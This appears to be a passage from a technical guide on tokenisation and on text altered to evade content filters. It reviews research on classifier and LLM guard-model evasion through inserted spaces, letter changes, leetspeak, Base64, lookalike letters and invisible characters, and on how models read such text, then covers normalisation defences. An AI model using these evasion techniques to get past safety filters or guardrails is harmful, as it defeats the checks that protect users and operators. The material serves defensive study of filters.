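The three methods can disagree about a misspelling such as "pinapple". In this example, all three use the earlier invented vocabulary plus two tokens, "pineapple" and "pina". Byte-pair encoding learned these two last, by joining "pine" to "apple" and "pin" to "a". Unigram assigns a probability of 0.02 to each single letter, 0.01 to "apple", 0.004 each to "pine" and "pineapple", 0.002 to "pin", and 0.001 each to "pi", "pina", "ap", "app" and "appl".

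Unigram doesn't have to try every segmentation. It finds the best cut for the first letter, the first two letters and so on, and builds each answer from the earlier ones, a procedure known as the Viterbi algorithm:

| Letters so far | Best cut | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| p | p | 0.02 |
| pi | pi | 0.001 |
| pin | pin | 0.002 |
| pina | pina | 0.001 |
| pinap | pina, p | 0.00002 |
| pinapp | pin, app | 0.000002 |
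| pinappl | pin, appl | 0.000002 |
| pinapple | pin, apple | 0.00002 |

After four and five letters, the best cut starts with "pina". At the sixth letter "pin, app" overtakes it, and Unigram can switch because it has kept the best cut for "pin". WordPiece has no way back once it has taken "pina". Leaving out the hash signs, the tokenisers return these pieces:

| Tokeniser | pineapple | pinapple |
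|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | pineapple | pin, apple |
| WordPiece | pineapple | pina, p, p, l, e |
| Unigram | pineapple | pin, apple |

Byte-pair encoding produces the better split here only because it learned the merges for "apple" before the one for "pina". A different training sample could have reversed that order and led to the worse split.

None of these splits helps the toy classifier, because it assigns its weight of 4 to the whole word. A classifier that uses context is more likely to catch the word from "pin" and "apple" than from "pina" and four single letters. For "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e", WordPiece and Unigram produce the same single letters and hyphens as byte-pair encoding. WordPiece splits the text at every hyphen before it looks for pieces, and Unigram has no piece that spans a hyphen.

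The choice between Unigram and byte-pair encoding matters little on ordinary text. Kudo found that translation systems using either one, with a single fixed segmentation per sentence, scored almost the same.

### Hate speech in 2018

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers and measured how split words affected them. Two used runs of one to five characters as features and were trained on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments, of which 13,590 were personal attacks. The other five used whole words and were trained on sets of 2,435 to 24,783 tweets. One of these five was a logistic regression, and the rest were neural networks that process words in sequence.

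For one test, the researchers put a space at a random place inside each content word of the hateful texts. The table gives F1 for the hate class, here on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the results of two repairs:

| Classifier | Features | Unaltered text | Space inside words | Trained on split words | All spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Wikipedia | characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
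| Simple neural network, Wikipedia | characters | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, 24,783 tweets | words | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | – |
| Recurrent network, 15,809 tweets | words | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | – |
| Convolutional and recurrent network, 24,783 tweets | words | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 | – |
| Same design, 15,809 tweets | words | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 | – |
| Same design, 2,435 tweets | words | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | – |

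The character models lost nothing because most of a word's character runs survive a single split. "Pineapple" contains 35 runs of one to five characters: nine single letters, eight pairs, seven triples, six runs of four and five runs of five. A space after "pine" breaks the ten runs that cross the gap and leaves the other 25 intact, while a word model loses its only feature for the word. But the test was mild for character models, since it split each word only once. With a separator between every two letters, only the nine single letters would survive.

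Word models usually replace any word outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token. Gröndahl and colleagues had a classifier that seemed unusually good at telling merely offensive tweets from hateful ones, and assigned 89% of the offensive ones to the harmless class. They discovered by accident that over 40% of the words in an average sentence were outside its vocabulary, and that it had learned to associate the unknown token with harmless text. Misspelling a word can therefore make a classifier like this more likely to label the text harmless.

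Doubling the training data by adding a randomly split copy of every text brought the word models back to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their original scores. The researchers had expected limited gains because the possible splits multiply with each word. A word like "pineapple" has eight gaps, so a sentence of ten such words has 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, combinations. The training presumably worked this well because the data needs to include only the halves of each word, not every combination of halves in a sentence.

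Removing every space from the training and test texts lowered the character models' scores by at most 0.03. This makes added spaces irrelevant but also discards the real word boundaries, so "wash a mug" becomes "washamug", which contains "ham". This false match does less damage here than in a word list because "ham" is only one of many features the classifier adds up. Word models can't use this method because a text without spaces is one long unknown word. When the researchers deleted the spaces from the test texts alone, every word model fell to 0.01 or below, and the character models fell to 0.54 and 0.56.

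Character features gave no protection against harmless words added to a hateful text. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to the way a classifier adds up the evidence for each label and picks the label with more. One hateful sentence makes a message hateful, however much pleasant text surrounds it. They therefore suggest a return to keyword methods, which respond to the presence of a listed word regardless of the surrounding text.

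Google's Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of online comments, later moved to a model that works on bytes. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid fixed vocabularies because misspellings and disguised words defeat them. Their model starts from the UTF-8 bytes of a comment. At each position it considers blocks of one to four bytes, scores each block size, and mixes the four block vectors in proportion to those scores. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the sequence length. The model learns the scoring along with its other parameters, so how it effectively splits a comment can vary with the text.

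A version with 102 million parameters averaged 0.910 across twelve languages on comments from the service's real traffic, compared with 0.840 for a customised BERT model with 235 million parameters. In English, the BERT model scored slightly higher, 0.982 to 0.977. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) reports that the new model beat every baseline on text with disguised characters, at all rates of alteration from 0% to 50%. Using bytes doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because a block of four bytes in "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" covers just two letters, and the layers above have to put the word together. Google is retiring the service, which will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

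### Toxic comments in 2019

A year after the hate-speech study, Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether classifiers that use context handle altered text better (*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, 2020). They used Wikipedia comments (159,000 for training and 64,000 for testing) and tweets (13,000 and 860). They changed letters inside toxic words and repeated harmless parts of the text at the end, but didn't add separators. To check that people still found the altered comments toxic, they collected 800 ratings from ten readers and found no statistically significant difference between the original and altered versions.

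The study reports recall, the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches:

| Classifier | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after | Loss | Tweets, before | Tweets, after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.344 | 58.2% | 0.621 | 0.246 | 60.4% |
| fastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 46.2% | 0.633 | 0.350 | 44.7% |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 35.9% | 0.596 | 0.350 | 41.3% |
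| BERT | 0.914 | 0.597 | 34.7% | 0.721 | 0.342 | 52.6% |

The fastText model builds word vectors partly from runs of characters, while ELMo and BERT also use the surrounding words. On the Wikipedia comments, the losses shrink steadily down the table, as one would expect if context helps. On the tweets, however, BERT lost more than fastText and ELMo, perhaps because tweets provide less context. These differences are less certain because there were only 860 test tweets.

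Most of the drop in detection came from letter changes. On the Wikipedia comments, letter changes alone reduced BERT's recall by 33.4%, while the added harmless text reduced it by only 3.6%. Kurita and colleagues attribute this to BERT's WordPiece tokeniser, which can split a word into entirely different pieces after a small change in spelling.

The researchers tried several repairs. Training BERT on altered text raised its recall on the altered Wikipedia comments from about 0.60 to 0.77, still well below the original 0.91. It also slightly lowered F1 on unaltered comments, from 0.685 to 0.653, and required the defenders to guess which words people would alter.

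Another repair was to train a model to restore altered words. The researchers changed 70% of the words in a large collection of text, and the model learned to predict the originals from the letters and the surrounding words. For the recipe service, such a model might restore "hem" to "ham" next to "cheese" but leave it unchanged next to "apron". Developers don't need to list the words that people will disguise, but they do need to know roughly what kinds of changes to expect. A classifier built on this model lost 28.1% of its recall to letter changes, compared with BERT's 33.4%, but it was less robust to added text. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities worked best, reaching a recall of 0.80 after both had trained on altered text.

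### Guard models in 2025

More recent guards have had similar trouble. In April 2025, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* reported near-complete evasion of some systems that check prompts for language models. In June, *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), from the security vendor HiddenLayer, tested nine classifiers. Its altered text turned 79% of one WordPiece classifier's detections into misses, but misled none of the three classifiers with Unigram tokenisers.

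A filter with a Unigram tokeniser is not necessarily safe. The nine classifiers differed in model family and training, so the tokeniser may not account for the whole gap. One of the Unigram classifiers had caught only 35.6% of the unaltered samples. Schulz and colleagues also cite other work that misled a Unigram filter, Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The first Prompt Guard also belonged to the DeBERTa family, which by their account typically uses Unigram, and it missed all but one of the 450 letter-spaced prompts.

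## How a language model recognises a word that has been split

A language model starts from the same kind of lookup table as the classifiers that miss split words. If its tokeniser cuts "pineapple" into "pine" and "apple", the model looks up a row for each piece, and neither row represents a pineapple. The layers above the table have to combine the pieces into a word, a process known as detokenisation. They do this in almost every text because tokenisers routinely split names and rare words. A deliberately split word needs the same process, although the split is unusual.

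### Counting the cuts

Most ways of cutting a word are non-canonical, meaning that the tokeniser would not normally produce them. Each of the *n* − 1 gaps in an *n*-letter word either has a cut or doesn't. If every substring of the word is in the vocabulary, this gives

number of segmentations = 2^(*n* − 1)

The word "ham" can be divided into pieces in four ways: "ham", "h, am", "ha, m" and "h, a, m". "Pineapple" can be divided in 2⁸ = 256 ways, only one of which is the canonical tokenization.

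A real vocabulary contains only some of the substrings. To count the segmentations it allows, a program goes through the word letter by letter. For each token that could end at the current letter, it looks up the number of ways to reach the start of that token, and it adds these numbers together. For the invented vocabulary from the first section (the single letters plus "pi", "pin", "pine", "ap", "app", "appl" and "apple"), the count ends at the twenty segmentations already mentioned:

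| Letters so far | Segmentations |
|---|---|
| p | 1 |
| pi | 2 |
| pin | 3 |
| pine | 4 |
| pinea | 4 |
| pineap | 8 |
| pineapp | 12 |
| pineappl | 16 |
| pineapple | 20 |

There are eight ways to split "pineap" into tokens. Four end in "p", one for each way to split "pinea", and four end in "ap", one for each way to split "pine". In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) use counts like these to pick segmentations at random, each with an equal chance.

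### Where the pieces meet

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already there. In simplified form, attention adds the following at position *i*:

the sum of *α*ᵢⱼ*v*(*x*ⱼ) over all positions *j* up to *i*

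Here *v*(*x*ⱼ) is a transformed copy of the vector at position *j*, and the weights *α*ᵢⱼ add up to 1. The sum stops at *i*, so no position receives information from later text. The position of "pine" receives nothing from the "apple" that follows, so the model can combine the pieces into the whole word only at the last piece.

For this to work, the model's weights have to favour pieces of the same word. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the first attention layer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, without running the model. They broke the formula for the attention score into six terms. One depends on which two tokens are paired, and for the token "tarian" it was highest with "Liber". Two others depend only on position and favour nearby tokens. Together, these three terms direct attention to nearby pieces that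 are likely to belong to the same word.

### Good and bad cuts

In June 2026, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced detokenisation through Llama 2-7B, a Meta model with 32 layers. They needed to know when the model had put a word together correctly, so they took 8,933 English words that its tokeniser keeps whole and cut them artificially. Each word then had two vectors to compare: *a*, at the last piece of the split word, and *b*, at the single token of the intact word. The researchers' measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity of the two near the end of the network:

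canonicity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Canonicity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

Where a word is cut greatly affects how well the model recognises it. After "ad" and "vanced", the model continued almost exactly as it would after the intact word "advanced", with tokens such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The split "sh" and "own" had a canonicity of 0.96, but "show" and "n" had only 0.29, and the model's top continuation completed the "n" as "nights". These cases are extreme, but they show that a cut that looks sensible to a person can be worse for the model than one that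 looks arbitrary.

### Swapping parts between two runs

To find out which components do the work, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of split words that share one piece. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Failed split | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po, or (0.91) | err, or (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | fo, lder (0.94) | fo, od (0.51) | 6,254 |

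The numbers in brackets are canonicity values. "Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so the difference in outcome must come from the earlier piece, and only attention can bring information about that piece to the last position. "Folder" and "food" start with the same piece, so the difference must come from the last piece and how the network processes it.

The researchers then used activation patching, which transfers part of one computation into another. They ran the model on "po, or" and saved the output of one component. Next they ran it on "err, or", replaced that component's output with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation continue normally. If the final vector now resembles "poor", the component carried information that the model uses to build the word. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

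gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Each term is the similarity to the intact word "poor". For pairs with the same last piece, the averages were 0.44 for the failed run, 0.91 for the successful run and 0.69 after a patch to the attention output in Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0). The patch closed 0.25 / 0.47 = 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, more than patching any other single component at any layer. Patching in attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

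Attention also passes information between separate words, so the effect might have had nothing to do with building words from their pieces. Busigin and Pinter checked this with phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for the split words and 6.2% for the phrases.

For pairs with the same first piece, patching attention closed just 1% of the gap, because attention produces nearly the same output in both runs. Patching the feed-forward network in Layer 1 closed 53% (52% in the paper's appendix). Attention thus carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. The signal is only very slightly aligned with the whole word's vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, and most of the word's representation is built afterwards.

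The two steps also work for words in more than two pieces, but they take more layers. The model had closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for words in two pieces, by Layer 5 for three and by Layer 6 for six. Information from the first piece reaches the last partly through the pieces in between. When the researchers corrupted all the middle positions at once, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and up to 21% in five-piece words. Splitting "pineapple" into single letters would give nine pieces, more than the study tested.

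Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they examined. The number of layers needed depended on how a model represents the order of its tokens. For two-piece words, models that encode the distance between tokens using rotary encoding needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. None of the twelve has more than 7.1 billion parameters, and their method works only for words that also exist as a single token. Rare words and names are always split, so they have no single-token version to compare with.

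### Predicting success from an early layer

If the early layers do most of the work, their vectors should already show whether a word will come together. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a simple probe. They averaged the vectors of successful splits (*μ*ₛ) and failed splits (*μ*𝒻) at the last piece, and took the direction from one average to the other:

*d* = (*μ*ₛ − *μ*𝒻) / |*μ*ₛ − *μ*𝒻|

The further a new vector lies along *d*, the more likely the model is to reconstruct the word. The researchers judged the probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For Llama 2-7B, it reached 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences, where guessing would give 0.5. The test was easier than real use because it included only the top and bottom fifths by canonicity. The probe also detects only that a word has formed,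 not which one, so it couldn't replace a filter for "pineapple".

### Does the model look words up?

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues described a different role for the feed-forward networks in an earlier paper, *From Tokens to Words* (2024). They proposed that a language model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary, and that the feed-forward networks retrieve whole words from this lexicon.

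Researchers took words that normally have a single token, split them at random into two to five pieces, and gave Llama 2-7B each split word after the text that had originally preceded it. At every layer, they checked which row of the lookup table was closest to the vector at the last piece. The closest row was that of the intact word for more than 80% of the words at the best layer, and for 93.2% of the words in at least one layer.

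Words with typing errors were harder to recover. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted one or inserted one, the model recovered about 40% of the words at the single best layer and 66% in at least one layer.

Kaplan and colleagues tested words that have no single token by inserting the vector from each word's last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of the words correctly with vectors from its best early layers. It failed to repeat 22.6% of them with vectors from any layer, so the inner lexicon may not contain every word the model processes.

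Part of the evidence for retrieval comes from deleting outputs of the feed-forward networks. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. The deletions also made the model worse at naming the capitals of countries whose names had been cut in two. It was right 88% of the time without deletions, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after deletions of the outputs that matched the country's name.

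Both studies find that attention gathers the pieces before the feed-forward network produces the word. They disagree about whether the network retrieves a stored entry. Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of the feed-forward network in Layer 1 from zero to its normal strength, and canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that retrieving a separate entry for each word would have produced a step or a threshold. This seems a weak test, because weakening an entry after retrieval would also make it fade gradually. The two accounts may also be closer than they first appear, because Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which a word can combine several vectors and can come from more than one layer.

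The two studies also seem to disagree about depth because they looked for different things. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the layer where the vector resembles the word's row in the lookup table, and found high recovery only from layer 8 onwards. Busigin and Pinter looked for the layer where the vector contains enough information for later layers to finish the word, which can come much earlier.

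### From recognising a word to answering a question

A model can recognise split words and still give a useless answer. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on questions cut into single characters, and the models kept between 62.0% and 90.8% of their normal performance (79.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). All three had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. A base model, which has not yet had this training, has learned only to continue text.

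Base models did very badly on questions cut into single characters. Asked for a recipe for canjeero, a flatbread, one began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues measured the share of output words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words, and no base model scored above 0.317. Most of the improvement came with instruction tuning.

Two further tests of Llama-3.1-8B count against the explanation that base models can't read the question. In one, the model had to repeat a word that the researchers had split in an unusual way. The base model was right 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the other, the model saw an unusually split word and a real misspelling, and had to say which was the misspelling. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

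Both models therefore recognise the word but seem to treat the unusual split as a spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model imitates the mistakes because its task is to continue the text in the same style. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in correct English however badly the question is written.

To find out which part of the tuning matters, they trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways:

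| Training data | Share of common words in output |
|---|---|
| Requests and responses, with the usual markers between them | 0.786 |
| Responses only, cut in two and arranged as request and response | 0.181 |
| Requests and responses, with no markers between them | 0.070 |

Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked, so special markers weren't necessary. But the model needed both real requests and a clear boundary between request and response. This fits the explanation that it learns to treat the response as a separate turn with its own style.

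The instruction-tuned models also wrote their replies in canonical tokens, even when the question was split into single characters. A filter that checks the output therefore receives the usual tokens.

Splitting text in unusual ways can even help a model when a task depends on letters. When its input was split into single characters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym. Single-character tokens expose the spelling that whole-word tokens hide. A recipe service that asks a model whether a message contains the letters of "ham" in order might get better answers by splitting the message into characters, though nobody in these studies tried it.

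### Other languages

English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the comparison in 27 languages, with three instruction-tuned models and six sets of tasks, and the average losses were considerable:

| Model | Normal score | Loss with random cuts | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

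The losses, given as percentages of the normal score, were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already cuts into many pieces. The same pattern appeared within English, where questions with more pieces per word were more likely to be answered wrongly after an unusual cut.

Unusual cuts usually produce more tokens, so Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether the extra length explained the losses. They repeated one set of tasks with unusual cuts that produced almost the same number of tokens as the canonical version. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the cuts matters as well as their number.

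The averages leave out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian. Qwen's tokeniser already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so it could hardly be split differently.

The English results in the first section suggested that a stronger protected model would read more altered text. The multilingual results support this within one model family but not between families. With random cuts, scores on a set of questions about short passages fell by 14.6% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 12.0% for the 8 billion model and 10.8% for the 14 billion model. But Llama lost more than twice as much as Qwen, even though their normal scores were almost the same. An operator who switches to another company's model can't predict from its normal scores how well it will read split words.

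The two studies also reached different conclusions about the type of task. Zheng and colleagues found that models coped better when they wrote a short answer than when they chose from a list. Ghosh and Jyothi report the opposite, but their figures are mixed. When text was split into single characters, Gemma's performance fell less on the short-answer tasks than on the others. Differences between the benchmarks may well affect the results more than the form of the answer does.

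### The same string or a new one

It is easy to confuse two kinds of split word. Someone can cut the same string differently, or add separators and so create a new string. With the invented tokeniser, the difference looks like this:

| | Same string, cut into letters | Hyphens added |
|---|---|---|
| Text | pineapple | p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e |
| Tokens | 16, 9, 14, 5, 1, 16, 16, 12, 5 | 16, 27, 9, 27, 14, 27, 5, 27, 1, 27, 16, 27, 16, 27, 12, 27, 5 |
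| Tokenisation | non-canonical | canonical |
| Filter that searches for "pineapple" | flags | misses |

A customer who types into a chat window controls only the text, and the service's tokeniser then splits it into tokens, normally in the canonical way. Non-canonical sequences arise when someone can pass token numbers directly to the model, or when developers change the vocabulary after training, as Ghosh and Jyothi point out. Separators are the more realistic problem for an ordinary recipe service, but most research on detokenisation concerns non-canonical sequences.

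Results for non-canonical token sequences don't automatically apply to words split by hyphens. In "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e", information from the first "p" has to travel past eight hyphens to reach the final "e", and no study described so far tested whether models can relay information across inserted characters. But hyphenated spellings occur in ordinary writing, for example when someone spells out a name, so a model may have learned from them in training. Its training data will have contained far fewer non-canonical sequences.

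Few studies have directly measured how well language models read words split by separators such as hyphens. The closest is *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, by Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025). They inserted several times as many invisible characters as there were visible ones, and report that many models still performed notably well. They found the same when they shuffled the letters inside nearly every word, which makes text almost unreadable for people. Invisible characters aren't hyphens, but both break up the tokens a model would normally receive.

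Kaplan and colleagues tested words with an inserted character, but their figure of about 40% combines these typing errors with deletions and swaps. The figure describes the vector at the end of a word and doesn't measure whether the model could answer a question about that word.

Two benchmarks include tasks similar to reading the hyphenated "pineapple". *CUTE* (2024) includes "inverse spelling", in which a model turns spaced letters back into a word. Zheng and colleagues included *CUTE* among their 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.0 on it with canonical tokens, but that score also covers other tasks, such as substituting letters. *SubTokenTest* (2026) has tasks closer to everyday use, such as reconstructing a text from a log of single keystrokes.

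There is much clearer evidence that language models can do the reverse task of splitting a word into letters. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on spelling 1,000 single-token words with a space between the letters, and it got 999 right. Its one mistake was writing "e" instead of "a" in "backend". GPT-3.5 was almost as accurate, although it used hyphens instead of spaces in 17 cases. Knowing how a token is spelled should help a model read spaced letters, but this result doesn't prove that it can recognise the word they form.

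### Where reading fails

Some alterations defeat the model as well as the filter. In October 2026, Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, tested five models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. He rewrote 300 harmful requests in six ways and recorded, among other things, how often a model misunderstood what it had to do. Each figure covers 1,500 responses:

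| Form of the request | Comprehension failures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.27% |
| Invisible characters | 0.67% |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 6.33% |
| Leetspeak | 36.47% |
| Base64 | 65.60% |

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits, so "ham" becomes "h4m" and some of the original letters remain. Base64 writes any data using 64 common characters. It takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six, and assigns a character to each group. This turns "ham" into "aGFt", which shares only an "a" with the original, by coincidence. To read it, a model has to carry out the conversion or have memorised the result.

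When the models misread a request, their answers were often still fluent. Several models wrote that they had decoded a Base64 request and then answered a different one. Gemma 3 4B responded to one such request with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party. Mistral 7B treated "573p-by-573p", leetspeak for "step-by-step", as the dimensions of an image.

The 0.67% figure provides little evidence about separators, because Maddula placed the invisible characters around the request and left its words intact. The leetspeak prompts also contained emojis, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the digits.

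More seriously, the test had no benign controls, which would have been harmless requests altered in the same ways. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the failure comes from difficulty reading the text and how much from the way these models handle harmful requests. The test also counted short refusals as safe responses, but a model can refuse without understanding the whole request, so some comprehension failures may have been missed. But the automated judge recorded more comprehension failures in leetspeak and Base64 than a human reviewer did, so Maddula warns that those rates may be too high. A test with harmless text, such as pineapple recipes, would avoid the first two problems.

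Across all seven forms, Gemma 2 9B misunderstood 2.9% of the prompts, while Mistral 7B misunderstood 40.4%. Larger models may do much better than either, so these rates don't show how well a current flagship model can read altered text.

A model that can run code has another way to read altered text. One line of a program can remove the hyphens from "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" or convert "aGFt" back into "ham", so the model doesn't have to recognise the word from its tokens. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that models acted on hidden text far more often when they had a tool for running code, especially when the prompt also gave them hints. An operator who wants to know which strings the protected model can read as "ham" has to test it with the tools it will have in use, because adding a code tool can enlarge that set even if the model and the filter stay the same.

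## Cleaning text before it is checked

An operator can put the same kind of program in front of the filter, so that "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" arrives there as "pineapple". Normalisation of this sort consists of several separate operations. Each one erases a certain kind of difference between strings, including in ordinary text where the difference means something. In this table, a dot stands for a space:

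| Operation | What it repairs | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | "n" plus a combining tilde → ñ | variant character in a Japanese name → ordinary character |
| NFKC | ｈａｍ → ham | 1½ cups → 11⁄2 cups |
| Removing invisible characters | "ham" with a zero-width space inside → ham | emoji of a woman cook → a woman and a frying pan |
| Mapping lookalike letters | "ham" with a Cyrillic "а" → ham | НАМ (Russian for "to us") → HAM |
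| Case folding | HAM → ham | ILIK (Turkish for "lukewarm") → ilik ("bone marrow") |
| Collapsing whitespace | pineapple··juice → pineapple·juice | indented Python program → program without indentation |
| Removing separators | p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e → pineapple | now·here → nowhere |

### Unicode's standard forms

Unicode often allows two ways to write the same character. Suppose the operator adds "piña", the Spanish word for pineapple, to the list. The "ñ" can be a single code point, 241, or an ordinary "n" (110) followed by a combining tilde (771) that appears above it. The two versions look identical, but a filter that lists only one misses the other. Converting text to NFC, one of Unicode's standard forms, removes the difference. The conversion splits every character into a base letter and its marks, puts the marks in a fixed order, and rejoins them wherever Unicode has a single code point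 for the combination. Both versions of "piña" become the same four code points.

NFC does almost no harm, though it replaces a few variant Chinese characters with their ordinary forms, which can change the spelling of a Japanese surname. It leaves most altered text unchanged, because the hyphens and Cyrillic letters used to alter it are already in standard form.

NFKC also replaces characters that the standard lists as variants of others. Full-width letters, which take up the same square as a Chinese character, become ordinary letters. Text copied from a PDF may contain a single character for the "fi" in "filo pastry", which NFKC turns into two letters. But the variants also include fractions and raised digits, and replacing those can change a number's value. NFKC replaces "½" with a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so "1½ cups" becomes "11⁄2 cups", or five and a half. Similarly, "2³ = 8" becomes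 "23 = 8".

Some programs also remove accents. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of AI-written text whose cleaning stage splits characters as NFKC does, deletes the combining marks and rejoins what is left. "Piña" becomes "pina" and "crème" becomes "creme", which English readers can still understand. In Thai, the same step would turn น้ำ (water) into นา (rice field), because Thai writes its tones and some of its vowels as combining marks. Mady and colleagues tested only English text.

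### Invisible characters

Some code points are normally invisible. A soft hyphen marks a place where a browser may break a long word, so someone who copies the nine-letter word "pineapple" from a web page may unknowingly paste a tenth character. A zero-width space also allows a line break, while joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring characters connect. NFC and NFKC leave all of these in place. Mady and colleagues delete every code point in Unicode's "format" category, which includes them all.

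Deleting zero-width spaces can join words that should be separate. Thai has no visible spaces between words, and some Thai text marks word boundaries with zero-width spaces. The same character should be deleted inside "pineapple" but replaced with an ordinary space between "now" and "here". *DeBERTa-ConPara* gives an example in which zero-width spaces replace two of the ordinary spaces in "This is a test". It shows the sentence restored with its spaces, whereas deletion alone would have produced "Thisisa test".

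Removing invisible characters can also change how ordinary text displays. The emoji of a woman cook consists of a woman, an invisible joiner and a frying pan, and without the joiner the phone displays two separate pictures. The Welsh flag emoji is a black flag followed by invisible tag characters, and removing them leaves a plain black flag.

In Persian, removing a non-joiner can change the meaning of a word. The phrases for "a letter" (as in mail) and "names of" contain the same six letters in the same order. Standard spelling puts a non-joiner after the fourth letter in "a letter" and after the third in "names of", so a program that deletes non-joiners makes the two phrases identical.

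### Lookalike letters

The Cyrillic "а" looks just like the Latin one but has a different code point, and NFKC doesn't connect the two because neither is a variant of the other. A program needs a separate table of lookalikes. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's standard on security, supplies one, along with a procedure for comparing strings. The procedure separates letters from their accents, drops invisible characters, replaces every character with a prototype from the table and separates the accents again. The standard calls the result a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if

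skeleton(*x*) = skeleton(*y*)

The table also covers letters that resemble each other within one alphabet. It replaces "m" with "rn", so the skeleton of "ham" is "harn". An operator who uses skeletons therefore has to convert the word list as well as the message, or the filter will look for "ham" in text that no longer contains an "m". With the converted list, a filter that accepts matches inside longer words will also flag "harness". Skeletons are meant only for comparison, so any reply should be based on the original message.

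Mady and colleagues instead use a hand-picked table that maps Cyrillic, Greek and full-width characters directly to the Latin letters they resemble. This would damage ordinary Russian. "Сахар" ("sugar") would become the Latin string "Caxap", and the middle word of "ДАЙТЕ НАМ РЕЦЕПТ" ("give us a recipe") would become "HAM".

A program can reduce this damage by looking at the rest of the word. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested two sanitisers, or cleaning programs, one of which changes Cyrillic letters only inside Latin words. It leaves the Russian "НАМ" unchanged. It also leaves an English "HAM" typed entirely in Cyrillic capitals, because the two consist of the same three code points. Only the surrounding words can show which one the customer meant.

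### Capitals

Case folding converts letters to a common form so that "HAM", "Ham" and "ham" match. Most filters need it, and it causes few mistakes in English, though it removes the capital letter that distinguishes Ham, a district of south-west London, from the meat.

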